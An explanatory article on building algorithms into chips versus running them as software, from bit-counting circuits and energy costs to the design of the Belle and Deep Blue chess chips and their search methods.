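# AI algorithms in hardware and in software, from chess chips to GPU matrix instructions

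## What is the difference between running an algorithm in software and building it into a chip?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or choosing a chess move. Engineers can write an algorithm as a program, which is a list of instructions that a general-purpose processor carries out, or they can build a circuit whose wiring performs the algorithm without a program.

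For inputs of a fixed size, a program and a circuit can compute exactly the same function. They differ in speed, energy use, hardware cost, and how easy the algorithm is to change. A programmer can edit a program in minutes, but the wiring of an ordinary chip is fixed once the chip is made.

### Gates, the clock and instructions

Digital chips consist of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A handful of transistors makes a gate, a circuit that takes in one or more bits (0s or 1s) and outputs a single bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of them is. Those two gates are enough to add two one-bit numbers. XOR gives the right-hand digit of the sum and AND gives the carry, so 1 + 1 gives 10, which is binary for two. Chains of such circuits, with a few more gates to pass the carries along, add longer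 numbers.

An adder of this kind is combinational logic, meaning that its output depends only on its present inputs. It does not work through a list of steps. All its gates are active at once, and the correct sum appears as soon as the signals have passed through the longest chain of gates.

A computation that takes several steps also needs memory and a way of keeping time. Registers, which typically hold a few dozen bits each, store values between steps. A clock signal makes them take in new values at regular intervals, called clock cycles. A 3-gigahertz processor goes through three billion cycles a second. The slowest chain of gates between two registers has to settle within one cycle, so a longer chain needs either a slower clock or an extra register in the middle that splits the work over two cycles.

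A general-purpose processor uses this machinery to run whatever program is in its memory. It fetches an instruction, which is stored as a number, and its gates decode that number into control signals for the rest of the chip, such as signals to read two registers and switch on the adder. It then executes the instruction, stores the result and moves on to the next. Each instruction does very little. It might add two numbers, compare them, load a value from memory, or jump to another place in the program if the last result was zero. Modern processors also overlap instructions, reorder them and predict which way a jump will go. This gets more done per cycle but uses more circuitry and energy for things other than the calculation.

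### One calculation in three forms

Counting the 1s in a 64-bit word is a small task that chess programs do constantly, because a word can hold one bit for each square of the board. If the 1s mark the white pawns, the count is the number of white pawns.

The simplest program is a loop. On each pass it isolates the lowest bit, adds it to a running total, shifts the word one place to the right, reduces a counter by one, and jumps back to the start unless the counter has reached zero. This takes five instructions per bit, or 320 for the 64-bit word.

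A programmer can make this much faster without changing the hardware. One method clears the lowest 1 in a word directly, so the loop runs once for each 1 instead of once for each bit. A faster method treats the word as 32 pairs of bits, adds the two bits in every pair at the same time, then adds the sums of neighbouring pairs, and so on. A well-known version needs only 12 arithmetic operations, including one multiplication.

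Many processors also have a single instruction that counts the 1 bits in a word. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, it is called POPCNT, for "population count". AMD introduced it in 2007 and Intel in 2008.

The third form is a dedicated circuit, a tree of adders. The first layer has 32 small adders, each of which adds two neighbouring bits. The second has 16, which add those results in pairs, and layers of 8, 4, 2 and 1 follow, making 63 adders in six layers. For the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, the layers would produce 1 2 1 0, then 3 1, then 4. The circuit is all combinational logic, so it needs no instructions.

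| Form | Instructions per word | What happens in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Loop over every bit | about 320 | 64 passes of five instructions |
| Pairwise addition in software | about 12 | 12 arithmetic operations |
| POPCNT | 1 | one fetch, decode and execute |
| Adder tree | 0 | six layers of adders |

POPCNT is fast because the processor contains a counting circuit much like this tree. The last two rows therefore describe similar hardware, except that POPCNT still needs a processor to fetch and decode it and to supply the word from a register. The distinction between hardware and software is a matter of degree, since a special instruction makes the inner step a circuit but leaves everything around it as a program that anyone can rewrite. Software can also be fast. A better algorithm alone reduced the work from 320 instructions to about 12, and for long arrays of words, programs that use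 a processor's vector instructions (which handle several values at once) can be faster than POPCNT.

### Where real chips sit on the scale

Roughly from the most general to the most specialised:

- A CPU (central processing unit) runs any program and copes well with long, irregular ones, but Ahsan, Dhungel and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Accelerators for Artificial Intelligence*, find it a poor fit for neural networks because of its limited parallelism and memory bandwidth.
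- A GPU (graphics processing unit) also runs programs, but on thousands of simple cores that do the same kind of calculation on many pieces of data at once.
- An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture, which costs it a factor of 10 to 100 in efficiency according to the lecture slides *Domain Specific Accelerators*.
- A programmable AI accelerator, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), still takes programs, but devotes its hardware to the arithmetic of neural networks.
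- A fixed-function ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) does one job, and at the extreme that job could be running a single neural network whose learned numbers are part of the wiring.

The order is only approximate. An FPGA can run an algorithm as a pure circuit, with no instructions, but its owner can later load a different circuit. The TPU is also an ASIC in the wider sense, a chip designed for a narrow family of tasks.

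The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which aligns two gene sequences by filling in a large table of scores, illustrates the trade-off between efficiency and development time. *Domain Specific Accelerators* reports that a restricted version took one day to program for a GPU and ran 25 times as efficiently there as on a CPU. Moving it to an FPGA took two months of design and tuning and improved efficiency by another factor of 4. An ASIC made from the same design would be 16 times as efficient as the FPGA, or about 1,600 times as efficient as the CPU.

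Processors with special instructions can come surprisingly close to the efficiency of an ASIC. Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips*, started with a general-purpose four-processor system that compressed high-definition video in software, using about 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC. They customised the processors step by step, first with broadly useful changes and then with hardware specific to the algorithm. The final version matched the ASIC's speed in a similar chip area and used no more than three times its energy. This was a heavily customised machine doing one task, so I wouldn't expect a single added instruction to do as well everywhere.

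### Where the saving comes from

Much of the energy saved by building an algorithm into a chip comes from not having to fetch and decode instructions. The often-quoted figures come from Horowitz's 2014 conference paper, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, and apply to 45-nanometre chips, which were made with an older manufacturing process than today's. *Domain Specific Accelerators* reproduces his breakdown of one add instruction, which uses about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a processor. The addition itself uses less than 1 picojoule, while fetching the instruction from a small on-chip memory uses 25, accessing the registers uses 6, and control uses most of the rest.

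The table lists this alongside figures for the same chip generation from *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) and *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016). Horowitz co-wrote the second paper. "Floating-point" numbers are stored in a form of scientific notation, and a cache is fast memory on the chip.

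| Step, on 45-nanometre chips | Picojoules | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer operation, such as an addition | 0.1 | Lee and Bruck |
| 16-bit integer multiplication | 0.62 | Pedram and colleagues |
| Floating-point operation | 0.4–3.7 | Lee and Bruck, from Horowitz |
| Cache access | 10–100 | Lee and Bruck, from Horowitz |
| Whole add instruction on a processor | about 70 | *Domain Specific Accelerators*, from Horowitz |
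| 64-bit access to memory off the chip | 1,300–2,600 | Lee and Bruck, from Horowitz |

The ratio of overhead to useful work varies a lot with the processor. For an older, 90-nanometre process, the textbook chapter *Domain-Specific Architectures* (2019) puts the overhead of a simple instruction at 125 picojoules, about 18 times the 7 picojoules used by a 32-bit addition. *Domain Specific Accelerators* gives 250 picojoules for an add instruction on a more complex 28-nanometre ARM processor, nearly 4,000 times the energy of the addition alone. In all of these cases, the arithmetic uses a small part of the energy.

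These numbers allow a rough energy estimate for the counting example, if every instruction uses as much energy as an add, 70 picojoules. The 320-instruction loop then uses about 22,000 picojoules, and POPCNT uses 70. The adder tree contains about 120 one-bit adders, a little under four times as many as a 32-bit adder, so it should use about 0.4 picojoules.

The circuit's advantage over POPCNT nearly disappears if the word has to come from memory off the chip, which takes 1,300 picojoules or more. POPCNT then uses about 1,370 picojoules in total and the circuit about 1,300, a saving of 5%. The loop still uses 17 times as much energy as the circuit, but switching from the loop to the single POPCNT instruction would already save nearly all of that difference.

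Pedram and colleagues point out that memory accounts for well over half of a computer system's power, so replacing only the part that calculates can improve energy efficiency by less than a factor of two. Memory uses this much energy mostly because of the length of its wires. A larger memory has longer wires, and the energy of an access grows roughly with the square root of the memory's size. In their figures, a 16-bit read takes 0.12 picojoules from a store of 16 words, 8 picojoules from a store of 4,000 words, and 640 picojoules from off-chip memory, while an addition takes 0.18 picojoules. A special circuit can therefore bring large gains only if the algorithm can do most of its work on data stored nearby.

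Newer manufacturing has widened the gap between the energy needed for arithmetic and for memory access. Lee and Bruck report that between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold, while access to standard off-chip memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. The stacked high-bandwidth memory sold with AI chips lowers this to 250–450 picojoules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation and about 5 for each bit read from main memory. At those rates, fetching a 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

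Doing many things at once is a further source of speed. Darwin, an accelerator for gene sequences, shows the two effects separately. According to *Domain Specific Accelerators*, an Intel processor takes 37 cycles and 81,000 picojoules to do one step of the Smith-Waterman calculation when the program uses no vector instructions. Darwin's circuit does the step in one cycle with 3.1 picojoules, of which the calculation itself uses only 0.3. Specialisation alone therefore reduces the number of cycles by a factor of 37. Because each circuit is tiny, Darwin has room for 64 groups of 64 of them, and this parallelism contributes another factor of about 4,000. The circuits can work in parallel because each entry in the score table depends only on its immediate neighbours, so little data has to move between circuits. If every step of an algorithm had to wait for the previous one, parallel circuits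 would add little to the factor of 37 from specialisation.

### What a fixed circuit costs

The first disadvantage of building an algorithm into a chip is the design time. The FPGA version of Smith-Waterman took two months to develop, compared with a day for the GPU version. Engineers could still correct the FPGA circuit by reloading it, but designers of a permanent chip have to find their mistakes before manufacture. They often have to rework the algorithm as well, because existing versions suit the balance of calculation and memory in an ordinary processor.

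A custom chip also has a high fixed cost for engineering, software and factory tooling before the first one is made. If that cost is *F*, each chip costs *c* to make, and the buyer needs *N* of them, the cost per chip is *F*/*N* + *c*. If *F* were $20 million, for example, the fixed part would be $20,000 per chip for a thousand chips and $20 per chip for a million. *Domain-Specific Architectures* says a custom chip is unlikely to make economic sense for a buyer who needs only 1,000. FPGAs have a lower fixed cost but bring smaller gains. A special instruction spreads its fixed cost across everyone who buys the processor, including those who never use the instruction.

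The last drawback is that nobody can change the circuit after the chip is made. Designers can make some settings adjustable, but only those they foresee needing to change. If someone later finds a better algorithm, the owner has to buy a new chip to use it, instead of installing an update as they could with software. How much this matters depends on how fast the algorithm is still improving, which is hard to know when the design begins.

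Game-tree search (working through possible moves and replies) and neural networks make a good pair for studying this choice because engineers have tried both as programs and in specialised hardware. The hardware ranges from the chess chip in IBM's Deep Blue, which had 1.5 million transistors according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, to the matrix instructions of today's GPUs. The two also make very different demands on a chip, since each step of a search depends on what the previous steps found, while a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions in an order known beforehand.

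## How can alpha-beta search be built into a chip?

A chess program chooses its move by trying out possible moves and replies, scoring the positions they lead to, and working back from those scores. The usual method is alpha-beta search, which makes the same choice as an exhaustive search to the same depth but skips lines that cannot change the result. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did most of this work on special-purpose chips. Their designer, Hsu (1999), describes each chip as a complete chess machine, with circuits that generate moves, score positions and control the search.

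### Minimax and its two bounds

Alpha-beta is a shortcut for an older method called minimax, which Claude Shannon proposed for chess in 1949. Minimax assumes that each side plays the move that is best for itself. Scores are from the computer's point of view, so a position takes the highest score among the positions one move later if the computer is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. The search stops at a chosen depth, measured in plies (one ply is one move by one player). The positions at that depth are the leaves of the search tree, and an evaluation function scores them by estimating who is ahead without searching further.

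Here is a two-ply tree in which the computer has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Computer's move | Scores after the opponent's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 8, 6 | 2 |
| C | 7, 5, 6 | 5 |

The computer should play C, which guarantees it at least 5. Minimax scores all nine leaves to find this out.

Alpha-beta search carries two numbers through the tree. Alpha is the score the computer can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already limit it to. Once alpha reaches or exceeds beta, the search can stop examining the position.

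Suppose the search takes the moves in the order A, B, C. It has to score all three replies to A, and the lowest is 3, so alpha becomes 3. The first reply to B scores 2, which sets beta to 2 for that position. The opponent can limit the computer to 2 after B, while A guarantees 3, so B is the worse move whatever the other two replies score. The search skips them and goes on to C, where all three replies score more than 3. After scoring seven leaves, it chooses C, as minimax did.

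In deeper trees the same thing happens on the computer's turns. Suppose the opponent has one reply that holds the computer to 5. If the search then finds that the computer has an answer worth 6 to a different reply, the opponent won't choose that reply, and the search can skip the computer's other answers to it.

### Why the order of moves matters so much

If the search had started with C, alpha would have been 5 by the time it reached A and B. It would have stopped searching A after the first reply (3) and B after the first reply (2), scoring five leaves in total. In the worst order, the search would take B first, then A, then C, and would reach the opponent's best reply to each move last. It would then score all nine leaves.

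No move order lets the search examine fewer than five leaves here. To prove that the computer can get a score of at least 5, the search has to examine one good move for the computer and every reply to it, which is three leaves. To prove that the computer can't get more, it has to examine every move and one good reply to each, which is also three leaves. The leaf reached when both sides play their best moves is in both groups, so the total is five.

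The same argument works for any tree with *b* moves in every position and a depth of *d* plies. The smallest possible number of leaves is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's 1975 analysis of alpha-beta made this result well known, though the Chessprogramming wiki credits it to Michael Levin in 1961. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, which gives these numbers:

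| Depth in plies | Leaves in minimax | Fewest leaves in alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 12 | about 3.4 billion billion | about 3.7 billion |

With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta can search about twice as deep as minimax for the same work. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 on average (the square root of 35) instead of 35. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) give a similar figure for chess machines in practice, where searching one more ply required a sixfold increase in search speed.

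Chess programs use quick guesses to decide which moves to search first, because a program that always knew the best move wouldn't need to search. Trying captures first is a good guess. Most of the moves in a full search are bad, and many of them leave a piece where the opponent can take it. If a move leaves the queen hanging, taking the queen is probably enough to refute it. Programs therefore start by trying to capture the most valuable piece with the least valuable piece that can take it, because the capturing piece may be lost in return.

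Captures also matter at the end of the search. If the last ply is a queen taking a defended pawn, a count of the pieces will show a pawn won but not that the queen is about to be captured. Programs handle this with quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth but considers only captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves. At each turn, the player can either make one of these moves or accept the current score, and the search ends when neither side has a useful capture left.

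Hsu cites an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth as much as four extra plies. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, while four more plies could multiply it by a thousand. Programs typically spend at least half their time in quiescence search, so a chess chip must find captures quickly.

### Belle's method

The Deep Blue chip took its method of finding moves from Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s and early 1980s. Belle started as a program that searched 200 positions a second. By 1981 it was a box of custom circuit boards that searched about 160,000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In *Belle Chess Hardware*, Condon and Thompson (1988) name speed as the hardware's advantage.

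Belle's move generator had 64 similar circuits, one for each square. To find a capture, it first identified the most valuable piece that the side to move could take, then the least valuable piece that could take it. According to the wiki, this idea goes back to Edward Fredkin and an earlier machine called CHEOPS. Belle also had an evaluation circuit, which took eight cycles to compute a full score. Its transposition table, which stored positions already searched, had room for about 128,000 entries.

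Belle ran the alpha-beta search in microcode, a small program of very wide instructions (64 bits each in Belle) that directly switch parts of the machine on and off. Belle therefore combined circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions with a stored program that controlled the sequence of steps.

Later designers made the move generator smaller. Hitech, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, used 64 chips, one for each square. Hsu, a student there, fitted a refined version of Belle's generator onto one chip with about 36,000 transistors. Hsu and colleagues say the design took about six months. The first version of the full Deep Blue chip, which added evaluation and search control, took more than three years.

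### Finding a move

The move generator in the 1997 chip is an 8 × 8 array of combinational logic, with one cell for each square of the board. Each cell records what is on its square in a four-bit register, enough for six kinds of piece in two colours and for an empty square. Wires link each cell to its neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and to the cells a knight's jump away, and Hsu and colleagues point out that this wiring contains the rules of chess.

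Suppose White is to move and has a pawn on c4, a knight on c3 and a rook on e1. Black has a queen on d5 and a pawn on e5. The squares between the rook and the black pawn are empty, and the other pieces can't capture anything.

The chip starts with a find-victim cycle. Every cell with a white piece sends signals in the directions that piece can capture. The c4 cell signals b5 and d5, the knight's cell signals the squares a knight could jump to, and the rook's cell sends signals along its row and column. Empty cells pass the rook's signal on, so it travels up through e2, e3 and e4 until the pawn on e5 blocks it.

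Each cell also has a receiver. If a signal arrives at a cell with a black piece, the receiver outputs a priority based on the value of that piece. In this position, the d5 cell outputs a queen's priority and the e5 cell a pawn's. An arbitration network compares the priorities from all 64 squares and selects the queen. If two equally valuable pieces could be captured, a fixed order of squares would decide between them.

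The find-attacker cycle then works in reverse. The d5 cell sends out signals as if it held a piece that could make every piece's moves backwards. A receiver responds if the signal matches the kind of piece on its square, so the knight on c3 and the pawn on c4 both respond. The priorities are now reversed, with pawns highest, so the same network selects c4, and the chip's first move is pawn takes queen.

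If the search needs another move, the chip has to mask the moves it has already tried. After it masks c4, another find-attacker cycle finds the knight's capture of the queen on d5. Once both attackers of d5 have been tried, the chip masks the queen as a victim and finds the rook's capture of the pawn on e5. Empty squares have the lowest priority as victims, so non-capturing moves come last in the normal part of the search.

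The chip also uses these signals to detect illegal moves and look for checks. If White's signals reach the black king, Black's last move was illegal, because it left the king where White could take it. The chip then goes straight back to the previous position. To look for checks, it sends signals from White's pieces and reverse signals from the black king at the same time. A white piece could give check from a square where the two kinds match. In the earlier version that Hsu and colleagues describe, separate circuits handle castling and en passant, an unusual pawn capture.

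The whole generator needs about 52,400 gates. Much smaller projects still use Belle's two steps. For example, a hobby chip on Tiny Tapeout has one command to find the most valuable victim and another to find the least valuable attacker.

### Scoring the position

The move generator and the evaluation function are separate circuits, so the chip starts evaluating a position while it is still generating moves. A program on a single processor would usually do these one after the other. If the score shows that the search can leave the position, the chip stops generating moves.

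*Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* explains that the ideal circuit, which would score everything about a position at once, would have been too big. Hsu therefore divided the evaluation into a fast part, which takes one cycle, and a slow part, which takes 11.

Fast evaluation covers the features that affect the score most and are easy to compute. It includes a running total of what each piece is worth on its current square. When the pawn takes the queen in the example, the chip removes the values for the pawn on c4 and the queen on d5 from the total and adds the value for the pawn on d5. It has three small memories for these values and doesn't need to add up the whole board again.

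The fast part also has circuits for endgames. One is an 8 × 8 array that checks whether a pawn can reach the far end of the board before the enemy king catches it. Others recognise endings that are usually drawn, and tables in read-only memory give the results of a few simple endings, such as king and pawn against king.

Slow evaluation covers features such as pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. A column of eight circuits, one for each row of the board, processes the board one column of squares at a time. The circuits' outputs select values from more than 40 small memories, and a tree of adders sums the results. The eight columns take eight cycles, and the last one needs three more to pass through the later stages.

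King safety shows how detailed the scoring is. Before a king has castled, the chip scores how safe it would be after castling on either side and in the centre. Each score takes account of the attacking pieces, the pawns sheltering the king and the control of nearby squares. The final score is a weighted sum of these three, with weights that depend on how easy it is to castle.

Slow evaluation takes up close to half of the chip's core, but the chip seldom needs it. In a typical 12-ply search of all moves, 60 to 90 percent of positions are off balance by more than a pawn, because the search includes many bad moves. If the fast score is far above or below the value it is compared with, the slow evaluation can't change the outcome. At realistic depths, only about 15 percent of positions need the slow score, so it adds an average of less than two cycles per position.

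The chip uses an estimate of the slow score to determine whether to compute the actual score. Nearby positions in the search tend to have similar slow scores, so a small circuit keeps a smoothed average of recent ones as the estimate. Hsu says that without it, the chip would have needed a wider safety margin around the fast score and computed the slow score more often.

### Controlling the search with a single test value

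The remaining circuits control whether the search goes deeper, tries another move or returns to the previous position. Belle used microcode for this, but the Deep Blue chip uses three state machines. A state machine consists of a register that holds the current stage of a procedure and combinational logic that computes the next stage from the current one and the incoming signals. It can repeat steps and choose between them as a program does, without fetching instructions. Two of the three also control the move generator indirectly.

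Ordinary alpha-beta search would need a fair amount of storage on a chip, because alpha and beta change as the search goes down the tree and the old values have to be available when it comes back up. A program keeps them on a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. The Deep Blue chip doesn't have a stack for these values because it uses null-window search (Hsu calls it minimum-window search), which only determines whether a position is better or worse than one test value.

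The test value stays the same throughout a search. Suppose it is 0, so the chip tests whether White is at least level. In the example position, the search has reached the quiescence stage and White is a pawn behind. The score is therefore below 0, and the chip looks for a capture that could raise it. It finds pawn takes queen, which puts White eight pawns ahead if a queen is worth nine. Black has no capture in reply, so White passes the test, and the chip can return that result without trying the knight or rook captures.

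If the first capture had failed, the chip would have tried the next one with the same test value. A failed move doesn't change any bound, and a successful one ends the search of the position, so the chip never has to save a "best score so far" for any position.

The disadvantage is that an exact score can take several searches. In the earlier tree, with C first, a search that tests for a score of at least 5 evaluates the three replies to C and succeeds. A second search then evaluates the first two replies to C and one reply each to A and B to show that the score is below 6. The two searches make seven leaf evaluations, two of them repeats, compared with five for ordinary alpha-beta in the same order.

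Exact scores are rarely necessary, though. Once the search has found a good move, it needs only one test for each of the others to check that it is worse. If a move turns out to be better, the computer can search it again with ordinary alpha-beta, or repeat the null-window search with a slightly higher test value each time. Hsu judges this approach to be about as efficient overall as ordinary alpha-beta.

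Belle may have done better than that. John Fishburn, who had written about this kind of search, recalled Thompson telling him that null windows had made Belle 1.5 times as fast. Fishburn wrote this down almost 30 years later, and the Chessprogramming wiki quotes him. He also describes how Belle avoided some repeat searches. When one move at the top of the tree beat the test value, Belle recorded it as the new best move without working out its exact score. It searched again only if a second move also beat that value, to find out which of the two was better.

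### Algorithms that are bad in software and good in hardware

The move generator does a lot of work that it doesn't use. To find one capture, it sends signals from every piece and considers all the possible victims, then repeats this for the next capture. Hsu says that computing all the moves to get one would be unacceptable in a program, which would have to execute instructions for each move. In the chip, the circuits for all the squares are there anyway and work at the same time, so computing all the moves takes no extra time.

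Masking the moves already tried is another example. Belle stored bits for each square to show which victims and attackers it had finished with. It needed a separate set of bits for each ply, because the search might go many plies deeper before coming back to try the next move. Hsu thought this stack of sets would need at least 64 levels. With two bits for each of 64 squares, that comes to more than 8,000 bits of memory.

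The Deep Blue chip recomputes the mask of moves already tried each time it needs it. The chip always generates moves in the same order, so the last move tried from a position determines which moves came before it. Belle's design already needed decoders to use its stored bits, and a modified decoder can produce the mask in about the same time and in less chip area. In software, storing the mask and reloading it would be faster.

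The third case is detecting repeated positions. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, so a computer that ignores repetition may let a winning game end in a draw. Programs usually turn each position into a number called a hash and look it up in a table. This takes O(1) time, meaning that the time doesn't grow with the number of earlier positions.

The 1997 chip detects repeated positions by comparing the current position with each of the last 32, which takes time proportional to the number of earlier positions, written O(*n*). For each earlier position, a circuit keeps count of how many pieces are now on different squares. If both sides bring out a knight and then put it back, the counts for the starting position go 1, 2, 1, 0, and the 0 means that the position has repeated. A hash lookup is faster for large *n*, but here *n* is only 32, and each step of the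 comparison takes one gate delay, while each step of a hash lookup takes a whole instruction.

The counts also let the chip recognise a draw one ply before it happens, which an ordinary hash lookup doesn't do. When a count is 1, a single move might bring the old position back, and the circuit checks whether that move is available. The detector uses about 20,000 gates, and the version of the chip that played Kasparov in 1996 didn't have one.

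### How fast is one chip?

Hsu gives these figures for the 1997 chip:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Transistors | about 1.5 million |
| Size | 1.4 cm × 1.4 cm |
| Manufacturing process | 0.6 micrometres |
| Clock cycle | 40–50 nanoseconds |
| Average cycles per position | about 10 |
| Positions per second | 2–2.5 million |
| Power | about 1 watt |

The chip's clock ran at only 20 to 25 megahertz, several times slower than that of a good PC of the time. At about 10 cycles per position, the chip spent 400 to 500 nanoseconds on each, which agrees with the stated speed. Hsu didn't try very hard to make the chip fast, because Deep Blue could use more chips instead. He thought a new design in a 0.35-micrometre process could reach about 30 million positions a second.

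According to Hsu, a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip does for one position. At that rate, the chip running at full speed would match a computer that carries out about 100 billion instructions a second. Hsu's conference slides give a range of 25 to 100 billion, which works out to between 10,000 and 40,000 instructions per position. For the simpler 1995 version, Hsu and colleagues assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position.

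Test games in early 1997 offer a more direct comparison between the chip and a PC. A hardware bug and a reduced clock speed had slowed the chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, which made it about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a PC with a 180-megahertz Pentium Pro processor. At normal speed, one chip would therefore have searched 7 to 14 times as many positions as the PC in the same time. The PC program must have spent about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles on each position, far fewer than 10,000 instructions would take.

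The two comparisons are consistent because the PC program did a different calculation. Each extra feature in a program's evaluation slows the search, so the programmer has a reason to keep only the most useful ones. On the chip, a feature that fits into the existing cycles takes up area but adds no time. The 40,000 instructions are best understood as the number needed to imitate the chip exactly, and a program written only to play good chess would use far fewer.

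The energy comparison also depends on how many instructions a program is assumed to need per position. At one watt and 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, the chip uses 0.4 to 0.5 microjoules per position. Horowitz measured 70 picojoules for an add instruction on a 45-nanometre processor, which is made with a much newer process than the chip. At that rate, a program that needed 40,000 instructions per position would use 2.8 microjoules, about six times as much as the chip, while one that needed only 3,000 would use 0.2 microjoules, less than the chip.

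### Dividing the search between software and chips

The chips search only the deepest part of the tree. In a 12-ply search, one of Deep Blue's 30 general-purpose processors searches the first four plies in software. This produces about a thousand times as many positions, which it divides among all 30 processors. They search the next four plies, also in software. The chips then search the last four plies and do the quiescence search. A factor of a thousand for four plies is about what alpha-beta should give with good move ordering, since 35² is 1,225.

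Because the tree grows so quickly, nearly all of its positions are near the bottom. In this example, software covers two thirds of the depth but handles less than 1 percent of the positions. The programmers could therefore use slow, complicated rules in the upper part of the tree without losing much speed.

They used this freedom mainly for search extensions, which look further ahead in lines where one side has few sensible choices. In the 1997 match, the software followed some forcing lines to about 40 plies, while the ordinary search reached about 12. Some experiments suggested that Deep Blue would have played considerably better with these extensions applied down to the quiescence search. Hsu decided that building the full set into the chip was too risky in the time available, though the chip has a few simple extensions.

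A processor starts a chip's search by writing to a particular memory address, after which it can prepare work for other chips. Hsu and colleagues estimated that a four-ply search took about a millisecond. Each processor controlled 16 chips, so it would have had to handle a finished search about every 60 microseconds. Two-ply searches are roughly 35 times shorter, so the processor would have had less than 2 microseconds for each, and the chips would probably have spent much of their time waiting. Longer chip searches would have been easier to keep up with, but would have left less of the tree to the software, which was more selective.

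Searching with many chips also wastes some work. Alpha-beta saves the most work when the result for one move is available before the next is searched, but chips working in parallel can't always wait for each other. On the smaller system of 1995, Hsu and colleagues measured an efficiency of about 80 percent for a simple search to a fixed depth. Efficiency could drop to around 50 percent in positions that needed very long calculations.

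A chip can also run the search without this division. Barrett and Isaac's *River Chess Engine Final Report* describes a student-built chess engine that runs alpha-beta and quiescence search on an FPGA and plays at a rating of about 2200, roughly strong amateur level.

In Deep Blue, software affected even the part of the search that ran on the chips. The evaluation circuits fixed which features a chip could recognise, but the value of each feature was stored in memory that software could rewrite. In the 1995 system, the host computer calculated new tables for each position in the game and loaded them onto all the chips before the search. Hsu's team also changed some of the values between games of the 1997 match.

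## What did chess chips gain, and why did ordinary computers overtake them?

Chess chips let machines search several plies deeper than the ordinary computers of their day, which helped Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. About nine years later, programs on ordinary PCs had reached the same level, though they still searched far fewer positions a second than Deep Blue. Processors had become faster, and programs had become much better at skipping moves that weren't worth searching, a kind of change nobody could make to a finished chip.

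### From Belle to Deep Blue

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them. Grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more, and Kasparov's was a little over 2800.

By the late 1970s, according to Hsu and colleagues, faster hardware had become the most effective way to improve a chess program. When Chess 4.5, the top program of the time, ran on a supercomputer ten times as fast as its usual machine, it played more than 200 rating points better.

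Special hardware offered a similar gain for much less money. Belle searched about eight plies, and in 1982 it became the first machine to play at the level of a US national master. That year it also beat the program Cray Blitz at the North American championship. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle cost $17,000 and Cray Blitz's supercomputer cost $10 million.

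HiTech, with its 64 move-generator chips, was among the top machines of the mid-1980s. Hsu then built ChipTest and Deep Thought around his one-chip move generator. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, but a year later Kasparov beat it easily in an exhibition match.

Hsu and colleagues used the result to estimate how fast a machine would have to be to play as well as Kasparov. Deep Thought was about 350 rating points behind him, and they allowed another 200 because he had studied its games. They expected each extra ply to add about 200 points, so the machine needed about three more plies, each requiring six times the speed. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would have to search about 150 million (700,000 × 6³).

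The first Deep Blue, with 216 chess chips, was still short of this speed when it played Kasparov in February 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then, Hsu says, Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov won the last two games. The 1997 machine had 480 improved chips and won the rematch. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give its average speed in the match as 126 million positions a second, close to the team's estimate.

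The table also includes Hydra, a later machine built with FPGAs. The last column converts each machine's speed into extra depth, counting each sixfold increase in speed as one ply.

| Machine | Positions per second | Result | Extra plies over Belle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, early 1980s | 160,000 | National master level | 0 |
| ChipTest, 1986–87 | 500,000 | Among the top chess machines | 0.6 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 700,000 | Beat a grandmaster in tournament play | 0.8 |
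| Deep Thought 2, 1991–95 | 3–5 million | Beat the Danish national team 3–1 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 | 3.2–3.6 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 | 3.7 |
| Hydra, 2005 | 200 million | Beat Michael Adams 5.5–0.5 | 4.0 |

Speed explains little of the difference between the results of the two Kasparov matches. The 1997 machine was at most 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor, enough to search about half a ply deeper. Campbell and colleagues had decided that Deep Blue already searched well enough, so they spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and many of the new ones addressed specific mistakes in earlier games. The better evaluation probably helped, but two six-game matches are too few to determine how much.

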